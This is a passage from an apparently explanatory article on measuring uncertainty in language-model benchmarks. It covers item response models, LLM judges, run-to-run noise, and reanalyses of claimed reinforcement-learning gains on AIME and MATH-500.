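Another option is to replace the questions regularly. MathArena does this with ArXivMath, which turns recent research papers into questions with a single answer. A language model drafts and checks the questions before a person reviews them. This process produced 103 questions in the first four months of 2026, or about 26 a month. The team doesn't let models search the web because the source papers are public, although mathematicians who use these models would normally have web search. Each new set may also be easier or harder than the last, so a higher score in April than in January doesn't necessarily mean models have improved. Rerunning the old models on the new questions would settle this, but it costs money and becomes impossible once a company withdraws a model.

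All these methods have to be maintained. A leak detector can find existing contamination, but *EvalSafetyGap* notes that it can't guarantee a test will stay clean.

### Problems generated from templates

A template replaces a problem's names and numbers with slots. Three slots with 50 possible values each define 125,000 problems, and a computer can draw as many of them as an evaluator wants. The larger pool of questions, which is hypothetical for AIME, then exists, and the evaluator actually draws from it at random instead of assuming so. Drawing more problems reduces the standard error as far as the budget allows.

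Singh's programming tasks came from 64 templates, 32 for each of two kinds of task. With 1,024 tasks of each kind, the 95% intervals for the effect of exposure ranged from ±0.4 to ±1.5 points. That precision applies only to tasks built from the same templates. A claim about programming in general would rest on a small sample of templates, and Qiu's results on GSM-Symbolic show how little information a second variant of the same template can add.

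Templates also limit which problems a test can include. The factorial question from AIME 2003, for example, is hard to turn into a template. If we replace each 3 with a 4, the same method works, but the answer has 24 digits, far too many for AIME. If we use a 2, the problem is trivial. Many contest problems similarly depend on one particular number or idea, so generated tests tend to contain routine problems whose numbers can change freely.

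Changing the numbers in benchmark problems doesn't stop developers from preparing models for them either. Balunovic and colleagues point out that altered problems rely on the same reasoning as the originals, so contamination can still raise scores. A developer who knows the templates can generate millions of practice problems from them, and a model trained on those will do well on the whole pool without necessarily being better at anything outside it.

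### Choosing between an old test and a new contest

A new 30-question contest removes the old leaks but is still a small sample. For a model that scores 80% in a single run, the typical error is 7.3 points. If leaks inflate the same model's MATH-500 score by 6 points, the typical error from bias and sampling combined is about 6.3 points. MATH-500 would then be a slightly more accurate measure of the model's ability on MATH-500-style problems than the contest would be of its ability on contest problems.

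The new contest has two advantages that this comparison leaves out. Researchers can estimate its sampling error from the results, but nobody outside the developer, and often nobody inside, knows whether leaked questions bias a MATH-500 score by 1 point or 15. The sampling error also shrinks as results from more contests are combined. The four answer-only contests that MathArena used in 2025 had 130 problems in total, which brings the standard error down to about 3.5 points. Averaging scores from several old tests is not guaranteed to reduce the bias, because leaks push all of them upwards.

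## The case for modelling ability and difficulty

Pooling several contests reduces sampling error, but comparing plain averages is fair only if every language model attempted the same problems. A language model that took only the easier contests would look better than it is. An item response model addresses this by estimating each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It uses the full record of each language model's answers to each question, most of which, on this view, an average discards.

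### The Rasch model

The simplest item response model is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for school tests around 1960. It gives each test-taker one number for ability, θ, and each question one number for difficulty, b. With p for the solve rate:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = θ − b

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so a solve rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero and the solve rate is 50%. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every question.

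| Difficulty of the question | Solve rate at ability 1 | Solve rate at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% |
| Average | 50% | 65% |

The formula can be used to compare results from different tests. Suppose one language model scores 80% on questions of difficulty −1 and another scores 60% on questions of difficulty 1. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, which puts the first model's ability at 0.39. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41, which puts the second at 1.41, so the second is stronger despite its lower score. This works only if other models have answered both sets of questions, because otherwise there is no way to tell which set is harder.

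When every model answers the same questions the same number of times, the Rasch model gives equal ability estimates to two models with equal totals, even if one solved the hardest 20 questions out of 30 and the other the easiest 20. Distinguishing them requires adding a slope for each question, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Questions with steeper slopes then count for more. On a single complete test, the basic Rasch model mainly offers a different account of the uncertainty.

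### From answers to an interval for ability

If the difficulties are known, the standard error of an ability estimate is

standard error of θ = 1 / √( Σ p(1 − p) )

with one term for each question answered. Take 30 questions, ten at each difficulty in the table, and a language model that gets 15 right. Its estimated ability is 1. The sum is 10 × (0.105 + 0.25 + 0.105) = 4.6, so the standard error is 0.47 and the 95% interval for ability runs from 0.09 to 1.91.

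That range corresponds to an expected score of 36% to 64% on these questions, while the ordinary formula gives 32% to 68%. The Rasch interval is narrower because it doesn't count the known differences in difficulty as noise. But it relies on the assumption that only ability and difficulty affect the solve rate.

In practice the difficulties are unknown too. A hierarchical Bayesian version assumes that the abilities come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and the difficulties from another. It estimates the centre and spread of both distributions from the data, together with the abilities and difficulties themselves. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of abilities and difficulties, each in proportion to how plausible it is given the results. The middle 95% of the values drawn for a model's ability form its 95% credible interval. To compare two models, one counts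 the draws in which the first has the higher ability.

The common distribution pulls extreme estimates towards the centre. If the other models' results in the example imply a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of 1 falls to about 0.82 and its interval becomes roughly 0 to 1.65. This matters most for a perfect score, because without the common distribution the Rasch model would estimate infinite ability for a language model that got all 30 questions right. The upper end of that language model's interval therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution.

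### When repeated runs agree too often

The Rasch model treats repeated runs as independent. If the formula gives a solve rate of 50%, the number of correct answers in four runs should vary like the number of heads in four coin tosses (binomial variation). But a language model may usually solve one question that is hard for other models and usually fail another, even if the formula gives 50% for both. Its four runs on either question then tend to agree, so the number of correct answers varies more from question to question than the formula predicts.

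Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a paper for a 2026 workshop, add this extra variation to a hierarchical Rasch model. In their beta-binomial version, ability and difficulty set only the average solve rate. The actual rate for a given model and question is a random draw around that average, and a single parameter, κ, controls how closely the draws cluster. For R runs of one question, the variance of the number of right answers is

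R p(1 − p) × ( 1 + (R − 1)/(κ + 1) )

The first part is the binomial variance. The second has the same form as the design effect for clustered questions.

If p is 0.5 and κ is 3, for example, four runs would all be correct or all be incorrect on 33% of such questions, compared with 12.5% for coin tosses. They would give as much information about the underlying average as 2.3 independent runs, and even unlimited runs would give only as much as κ + 1, or four, independent runs.

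Buran and Čadek fitted both versions to AIME 2025 and to Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The beta-binomial version fitted both benchmarks markedly better. They conclude that standard approaches substantially underestimate uncertainty. This affects both comparisons between pairs of models and methods that choose which question to run next. The warning applies most clearly to pooled intervals, and less to Miller's method.

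The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995 between rankings. If this is the usual Spearman rank correlation, a list of 20 models could have three pairs of adjacent models swapped and still reach 0.995.

A similar pattern appears in security testing. *HoF-Bench* (2026) had language models search repeatedly for known software vulnerabilities and compared the two versions of the statistical model by how well each was expected to predict unseen results. The beta-binomial version scored 155 points higher on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 21. Adding a slope for each vulnerability did not improve the score.

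Repeated runs of a single system can also be modelled. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes the system's solve rates with a mixture of beta distributions, which can represent separate groups of easy, hard and uncertain tasks. With five trials per task, its estimates were close to reference results from 80 trials.

### What NIST gains from a statistical model

Keller and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, argue for a wider family of methods called generalized linear mixed models. These include versions of the Rasch model in which question difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. The estimated curve describes the larger pool of questions as well as the ones on the test.

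Averaging the solve rate over the whole difficulty curve gives an estimate of accuracy on the pool, which can differ a lot from the solve rate on a typical question. If difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a language model of ability 2 solves a question of average difficulty 88% of the time but averages about 78% over the pool. The average is lower because very hard questions reduce the model's score by more than very easy ones can raise it.

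Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA Diamond, the mixed model gave similar estimates of accuracy to two methods based on averages, but narrower intervals for the larger pool. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says this gain depends on the statistical model being well specified. If the real difficulties don't follow the assumed curve, for example because a test has many easy questions and a few nearly impossible ones, the narrower interval may be wrong. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

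The summary also shows that tasks with similar average scores can vary in different ways. The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. A model's repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic problems, but its performance varied more from question to question. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table task and from running the logic task more times.

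The difficulty estimates also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates, so a test balanced by those labels may not be balanced for language models.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI compares a model's capability to a chess player's Elo rating and a benchmark's difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method.

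The current formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, adds a slope α to the Rasch model:

expected score = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−α(C − D)) )

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points on WeirdML, but over only 13 on ARC-AGI.

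These slopes help interpret small leads on the index, such as GPT-6 Astra's 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. A two-point gap corresponds to a difference in expected score of at most 4 percentage points on WeirdML and 10 on ARC-AGI. The difference would be close to zero on benchmarks that are much too hard or much too easy for both models.

Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once with Bayesian methods and publishes 90% credible intervals. It estimates a noise level for each benchmark from how far the scores scatter around the fitted curve, without using the number of questions. That noise therefore includes sampling error, differences in set-up and the unusual strength of some models at some kinds of task. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two have no interval, and every other interval describes a position relative to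 them.

A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A frontier model's AIME score of 97% wouldn't count towards the four, but the index would still use it if the model qualified.

### Breaking a tie at 96.67%

Some researchers use information beyond the test answers. In *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a language model may fail to solve a problem but still recognise which of two solutions is better, so they use these judgements to adjust the model's score.

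For each question, other models write pairs of solutions and the model under test picks the better one in each pair. A further model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads one of these comparisons and predicts the probability that the tested model answered the question correctly. It makes the same prediction for ten more comparisons, and the method averages those ten. The adjusted score for the question is

actual score + average of the ten predictions − first prediction

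If the model answered correctly and the first prediction was 0.9 while the other ten averaged 0.8, the question counts as 0.9 instead of 1. This adjustment lowers the question's score because an unusually favourable comparison may be a sign of a lucky answer. All the comparisons come from the same process, so the adjustments average out to zero in the long run and don't bias the overall score.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 29 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions correctly (96.67%). GPT-5.2 had the higher adjusted score, and Dong and colleagues suggest that their method captures differences in quality that the plain score does not show. They also applied it to a subset of 15 questions, on which the two models tied again at 93.33%.

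| Questions | Who wrote the solutions | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | GPT-5 mini | 96.88% | 92.67% |
| 30 | GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.65% | 95.87% |
| 15 | GPT-5 mini | 96.93% | 99.93% |
| 15 | GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.43% | 97.77% |
| 15 | GPT-5 mini and QwQ-32B | 97.51% | 96.68% |
| 15 | GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, judged on correctness alone | 97.45% | 95.88% |

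The separation is far from certain. On the 15 questions, the order depends on who wrote the solutions and on the prompt's instructions for judging them. Gemini 3 Flash also makes the predictions while being one of the models evaluated. Dong and colleagues publish no intervals for the adjusted scores, although their theory provides for them. If the two models missed different questions, the ordinary paired interval for the gap would be about ±9 points, much wider than the adjusted gaps of 4.2 and 1.8 points.

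Even in theory, the method can reduce only run noise. Under its variance formula, differences between questions contribute as much variance as before, so the error from sampling only 30 questions remains.

The method also probably doesn't reduce run noise in this experiment. To do so, the comparison has to carry some information about the luck in the model's answer. Dong and colleagues argue that it does because the same model produces both, but the comparison prompt contains the problem and the two solutions, not the model's own answer, which comes from a separate request. If the random draws in the two requests are independent, the comparison can't show whether the answer to a given question was lucky. By the paper's theory, the gain is then zero, and imperfect predictions would add noise. The paper's simulation avoids this difficulty because it gives the answers and the solutions a shared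 random component.

The results on real tests look better than this argument suggests. On the first subset of 15 AIME questions, the adjusted score was closer to the full-test score than the plain score was for eight of ten models. But seven of the ten had scored lower on the subset than on the full test, so a general upward shift would have improved most of their estimates at once. The eight successes are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be. Running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash many more times on the same 30 questions would be a more direct way to break the tie.

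### When a language model does the grading

Unlike AIME, essays and open-ended advice have no answer key, and evaluators often use a language model to grade them. This adds an error that more questions cannot remove. Suppose the judge gives every answer from one model 0.3 points too much because of its style. That model's average will be 0.3 points too high whether the benchmark has 30 questions or 30,000.

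Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect with 350,000 judgements. The main experiment used nine judges, who scored answers from 0 to 5. For a comparison of systems on the same questions with the same judges, the error variance of each system's score is

σ²_sq/n_q + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sqj/(n_q n_j) + σ²_e/(n_q n_j n_r)

Here n_q, n_j and n_r are the numbers of questions, judges and repeats. The first term reflects systems doing better on some questions than others, and the second reflects judges favouring particular systems. The third reflects how a particular judge responds to a particular answer, and the fourth is noise between repeated runs of the judging. A judge who is equally harsh to every system adds nothing, because the harshness cancels out when systems are compared.

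Only the second term does not depend on n_q, so with a single judge and unlimited questions, the other terms vanish and σ²_sj remains. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, a gap between two systems had to reach 0.63 points to be significant with 30 questions and 0.54 with 80. We calculate from Anand's variance estimates that the gap would still have to reach about 0.47 points with unlimited questions.

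Anand also expresses this limit as reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between systems. With one judge, it can't exceed

σ²_s / ( σ²_s + σ²_sj )

where σ²_s is the variance of the systems' true scores. On MT-Bench the limit was 0.60, below the conventional target of 0.8. But the nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With the six current models alone, the limit rose to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 25 to five. Three of the four question sets then passed 0.8 with a single judge, so the problem is much less severe with good judges.

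The ordinary interval does not account for this error. Anand found that resampling only the questions, as a careful evaluator might do today, gave intervals 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow. Adding judges helps if they are different models. Running the same model through a second provider produced only 1.4% to 5% as much disagreement as using distinct models. Even a varied panel can't remove a preference that all its judges share, such as a preference for longer answers.

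Changing the judge's task had the largest effect. When four judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving marks, they almost stopped favouring particular systems, and the single-judge limit rose to 0.986. The final analysis of this smaller experiment covered only 11 systems, but the lower end of the interval, 0.934, was still above every limit for marks out of five. However, choosing between answers introduced another bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Each pair therefore needs judging in both orders.

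### Where the statistical models can fail

The Rasch model and the Epoch index both assign each language model a single ability, although language models have uneven skills. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini) found that rankings on MMLU vary substantially between subjects. Some statistical models include several abilities, but this requires estimating more numbers from the same results.

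Another common assumption is that questions are unrelated once one accounts for ability and difficulty. Llewellyn and Gray relax this assumption in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* by grouping prompts with similar meanings in a hierarchical Bayesian model. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced the average error by 4% to 73%, which suggests that the assumption is nearly harmless on some tests and very damaging on others.

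Statistical assumptions matter more when a test is small. Dong and colleagues warn that on a test the size of AIME, Bayesian results can depend heavily on the distribution assumed at the start. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, explains that a small test with questions of similar difficulty is sensitive only to models near that level, while one with widely varying difficulty covers more models but has few questions suited to each.

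The standard error formula shows how little information an easy test gives about a strong model's ability. A question with a solve rate of 50% contributes 0.25 to the sum, while one with a solve rate of 97% contributes only 0.03. If a model solves each AIME question 97% of the time, a single run gives an ability interval equivalent to expected scores from about 80% to 99.6%. Unlike the range from the ordinary formula, this one stays between 0% and 100%, but it is far too wide to separate the leading models.

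Wang objects that run noise makes item response models unreliable, and cites earlier studies in which these models worked poorly on language model data. When run noise is high, a few answers can't show whether a question is hard or the language models were unlucky. Suppose ten language models of known and equal ability each answer a question once, and five get it right. The 95% interval for the question's difficulty then extends about 1.2 points either side of the estimate, which for those models means a solve rate between 22% and 78%. Repeated runs narrow this range, but by less than expected if the runs tend to agree with each other, as they do on AIME 2025.

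The objection is strongest against conclusions about single questions. Some evaluators remove questions that strong models miss and weak models solve, assuming the questions are faulty, but random variation between runs can produce the same pattern. Estimates of overall ability are less affected because errors in the estimated difficulties partly cancel out over the whole test. NIST's finding about chemistry is also safer than a conclusion about any one chemistry question because it uses many questions.

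Wang also doubts that one interval per model is enough for a leaderboard. Two versions of the same model may fail almost the same questions, so a small gap between them can be reliable, while the same gap between unrelated models might not be. The Rasch model can't make this distinction because it assumes that any two models of equal ability are equally likely to solve each question, and that their successes and failures are otherwise unrelated. For two closely related models, a paired comparison of their answers uses information that the Rasch model leaves out.

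## Does noise overturn published conclusions?

Papers on training methods usually compare a model before and after extra training. The claimed gain is often only a few points on AIME or a similar test, small enough that chance could have produced it. Several researchers have rerun or reanalysed published comparisons, and some claims held up much better than others.

### Twenty runs of nine small models

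The most detailed rerun is in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine small open models that produce long chains of reasoning. Each had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Six were 1.5-billion-parameter models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill) and five versions of it that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. The other three were trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model.

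The researchers ran each model 20 times with different random seeds on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a set of 40 questions from the contests that lead to the AIME. They reported a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the widest variation on the two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

The upper figure, 15 points, is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs on AIME. It can't be a standard deviation, because when a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score is at most 9.1 points, reached when every solve rate is 50%. In the paper's main results, the same nine models have standard deviations of 3.2 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the best and worst of 20 runs would typically be 15 points apart.

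Even the smaller figures are large compared with the gains that training papers report. A model that averages 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points will often score 23% in one run and 37% in another. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size. Averaging ten runs would give this model's score a standard error of 1.6 points.

### Which training gains held up

They then tested a longer list of models under one standard set-up, with ten runs on each year's AIME. The table shows R1-Distill and five of the models that developers trained from it with reinforcement learning. The columns headed "in standard errors" are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations and include only run noise.

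| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | In standard errors | AIME 2025 | Gain | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7% | | | 22.3% | | |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | +8.3 | 3.2 | 30.3% | +8.0 | 3.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | +7.6 | 3.7 | 27.0% | +4.7 | 2.3 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | +6.0 | 2.6 | 24.0% | +1.7 | 0.7 |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | +3.3 | 1.4 | 24.0% | +1.7 | 0.8 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | +1.0 | 0.5 | 24.7% | +2.4 | 0.9 |

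Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks. They find no significant gain for Open-RS3 or STILL-3, and judge that FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2024 did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. They don't describe the significance test they used or report a question-by-question comparison.

The paper's conclusion about STILL-3 depends on how many comparisons are counted. With ten runs per model, a single gain must be about 2.1 standard errors to be significant, and STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors. But the paper compares nine models with R1-Distill, and dividing the 5% threshold by nine raises the requirement to about 3.15 standard errors. At that threshold, DeepScaleR passes narrowly on AIME 2024 and more easily on AIME 2025, FastCuRL passes only on AIME 2024, and STILL-3 fails on both. These results match the paper's conclusions.

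Hochlehnert and colleagues make a weaker argument when they also point out that the improved scores all lie within the range of R1-Distill's individual runs. This is a good reason to distrust a gain seen in one run, but it is too strict a test for averages of ten runs. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is less than two standard deviations of R1-Distill's single-run scores, but more than three standard errors of the difference between the averages.

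A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 12.3% on AIME 2024, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to 30.5% for OpenThinker and 19.0% for s1.1. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains when developers started from a base model, which has had no training in following instructions. Accounting for noise therefore overturned several claims about further training of R1-Distill, but it didn't show that reinforcement learning fails in general.

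### Why some scores fell so far

The largest drops need a separate explanation. Open-RS3 scored 29.7% on AIME 2024 in the rerun, down from the 46.7% its developers had reported. DeepScaleR scored 37.0%, down from a reported 43.1%.

Many of the original evaluations had already averaged over repeated runs, so their scores did not come from lucky single runs. Of the 21 models whose original settings Hochlehnert and colleagues list, 12 had scores based on 16 to 64 runs, and only three are listed with a single run. They give 32 runs for Open-RS3 and 16 for DeepScaleR. If those numbers are right, chance could just about explain DeepScaleR's drop of 6.1 points, which is about 2.3 standard errors, but not Open-RS3's drop of 17 points, which is about 10 standard errors.

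The score of 46.7% may not be an average of 32 runs, because it is exactly 14 questions out of 30. A single run always gives a whole number of questions, but an average of 32 runs would do so only about one time in 32. Even if the score came from one run, luck is a poor explanation for the drop. Open-RS3's scores had a standard deviation of 4.6 points in the rerun, so the best of 20 runs would typically be about 9 points above average, which is half of the drop.

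The set-up probably accounts for much of the rest, although the study doesn't isolate the cause. Open-RS3's developers used the same evaluation program as Hochlehnert and colleagues, LightEval, and the same limit of 32,768 tokens per reply. The sampling settings are also an unlikely cause, because the rerun used settings tuned for each model, which should have raised Open-RS3's score. The remaining candidates are differences in hardware, software versions or prompts, or in how the developers chose the score they published.

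Several of these choices can affect scores as much as a training method does. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, average accuracy changed by up to 15 points, and when they varied top-p, it changed by up to 8. Accuracy also fell when they shortened the token limit, which cut off some responses before the answer, and when they left out the prompt format the model had learned in training.

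They recommend finding the best temperature for each model before comparing models. This is fairer than using one temperature that happens to suit one of them, but it adds a small bias if the evaluator tunes on the test itself. Suppose temperature makes no difference and an evaluator tries 11 settings with ten runs each. With a standard deviation of 5 points per run, the best setting will look about 2.5 points better than average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using different questions to choose the temperature.

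### Hardware, software and rounding

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters with different graphics processors (GPUs). On AIME 2024, one Open-RS model's scores varied by up to 8 points between clusters, and the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill's scores varied by up to 6.

These ranges include some run-to-run noise. If each cluster's score is an average of ten runs, the paper's default for AIME, its standard error is about 2 points. The highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points even on identical hardware. A range of 6 points would not be surprising, but a range of 8 points would be fairly unlikely without a real difference between clusters.

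The same model can give different answers on different clusters because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on details such as how many questions the computer processes at once. If two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and every later token depends on that choice.

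According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changes in batch size, number of GPUs or GPU version can significantly alter a model's responses. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, whose long replies give an early difference more time to grow. It occurs even with greedy decoding (temperature 0), so an evaluator who reruns a test at that setting on another machine may get a different score.

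If rounding differences between machines change the model's output at random, without favouring either machine, they act like a new seed, and averaging over runs removes most of their effect. But a fault in one machine's software, or a prompt template that one program applies and another omits, shifts every run in the same direction. More runs can't remove this shift, so Hochlehnert and colleagues published their whole software environment for others to reuse.

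Their comparison of two evaluation programs shows how hard it is to tell the two kinds of difference apart. R1-Distill averaged 26.6% on AIME 2024 with both programs. The fine-tuned model s1.1 averaged 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each average came from three runs, or 90 answers, so the gap for s1.1 is four correct answers. Given how much s1.1's scores usually vary between runs, that gap is about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance.

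### Gains that disappeared on AIME 2025

A gain can be well above run-to-run noise on one test and absent on another. Two developers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with reinforcement learning to produce LIMR and Oat-Zero. The rerun confirmed the models' gains on AIME 2024 but found almost none on AIME 2025.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 8.7% |
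| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |

LIMR's 10-point gain on AIME 2024 is more than six standard errors when only run noise is counted. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the pattern as overfitting, meaning that a model has adapted to a particular test rather than to the skill it is meant to measure. Leaked questions are one possible cause.

The harder test explains part of the difference. Many of its questions are far too hard for a model that starts at 8.7%, so the same improvement in ability adds fewer points. But if LIMR's odds of success had risen by the same factor on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024, it would have scored about 14%, and it scored only 7.8%. The rest of the gap may be due to the choice of questions. Each year has a different set of 30, and LIMR's training may have suited more of the 2024 ones. Running the test ten times doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because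 every run uses the same questions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues go further and say that models trained by reinforcement learning are very prone to overfitting, while fine-tuned ones generalise better. The gains over the starting models partly support this. Of the fine-tuned models, OpenThinker gained about 18 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and s1.1 gained more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. But DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which were trained by reinforcement learning, also gained about as much on one test as on the other, roughly 8 and 16 points respectively.

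Raw scores are a poor guide here. Two fine-tuned models, OpenR1 and OpenThinker2, fell by 12 to 13 points between the two tests, about twice as far as DeepScaleR, but they also started from higher scores.

### Run noise in 100,000 comparisons

Wang measured noise on a much larger scale, comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question across many tests. Where the data included several answers to each question, Wang also split the noise in the gap between two models' scores into run noise and question noise. For MATH-500, each model answered each question about 1,000 times.

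On MATH-500, the standard error due to run noise was typically more than twice that due to question noise. Run noise also tended to be larger on other tests at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.

This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that most of the variation in a single model's results lies between problems. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so pairing their results cancels most of the question noise and leaves the run noise.

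Wang describes the balance with a simple theory. Suppose solve rates follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average score. This distribution puts many questions near 0 or 1 and fewer in between. For one answer to a randomly chosen question, the variance then splits equally:

p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)/2 from questions + p(1 − p)/2 from runs

Now take two models with identical solve rates on every question. The question noise in their difference is zero, and the run noise of the two models adds up:

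0 + p(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − p)/2 = p(1 − p)

The total is the same as for a single model, which explains Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one score. The rule fitted most tests well, even some with a different split between the two kinds of noise.

When run noise is larger than question noise, extra runs are an easy way to detect smaller differences. Suppose two models score about 80% on MATH-500, and the standard error from question noise is half that from run noise. With one run each, a gap must reach about 3.5 points to be significant. With ten runs each, 1.9 points are enough, and unlimited runs would lower the threshold only to 1.6.

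Averaging can also make an inconclusive result significant. In one of Wang's examples, two versions of a model started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), and one stayed ahead of the other on SWE-bench Verified as training continued. Comparing one set of answers from each version gave a lead of 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. When Wang averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints for each version, the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors. The versions were so alike that the standard error from question noise was only about a sixth of that from run noise.

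By the same reasoning, DeepScaleR's gain over R1-Distill on AIME 2024 is 3.2 standard errors if the 30 questions are fixed. For a larger pool of questions, the result depends on how alike the two models are. If question noise has half the standard error of run noise, the typical upper limit on MATH-500, the gain shrinks to 1.7 standard errors. If the ratio is a sixth, as in the SWE-bench example, the gain is still 2.8. AIME 2024 alone can't settle whether DeepScaleR is better, but it also scored higher than R1-Distill on the other five tests in the rerun, and Ye's analysis of 1,060 problems favoured it as well.

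### Limits of averaging

Wang found exceptions to the general pattern. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score close to chance make nearly unrelated guesses, and the noise is higher than the theory predicts. Low temperatures can also make question noise the larger part of the total noise, as on CRUXEval. All the data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the findings may not apply to essays or conversations. Wang also did not adjust for clusters of related questions.

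A highly significant difference can also be unimportant. If one model solves each question 60% of the time and another 61%, enough runs will show that the second is better. But if the questions are true-or-false, users could ask either model each one many times and take the most common answer, which would almost always be right.

The model with the higher average can even be the worse choice for some purposes. Wang imagines one model that solves half the questions every time and never solves the rest, and another that solves every question 10% of the time. The first has the higher average, 50% to 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the second model will eventually solve every question through repeated attempts.

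An average also doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions and one that has a 97% chance of solving each question both average 97%. But the first would get 97% of the questions right in all five of five runs, and the second only about 86%. Someone who needs the right answer every time should look at the results for each question as well.

Luck during training also causes error. Training a model twice with the same method but different random seeds produces two slightly different models. Wang compared such pairs and found statistically significant differences more often than the expected 5% of the time on the Natural Questions test, but less often on HellaSwag. A significant gain may thus be real for one trained model without being due to the new method. Hochlehnert and colleagues couldn't check for this in their rerun because they evaluated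 models that were already trained.

### Nine models and 36 comparisons

A leaderboard implies many comparisons. In a case study accompanying the software library *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' MMLU scores from the 2024 report on Llama 3. The scores ranged from 69.4% for Llama 3 8B to 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The nine models form 36 pairs, eight of which are neighbours in the ranking.

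Chandrahas used Holm's method, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, to correct for the 36 comparisons. Each pair of models has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35, and so on until the largest is multiplied by 1. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. A gap counts as significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

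| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points | 0.065 |
| Mixtral 8x22B over GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 points | 0.0036 |
| Nemotron-4 340B over Mixtral 8x22B | 5.7 points | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points | 0.065 |
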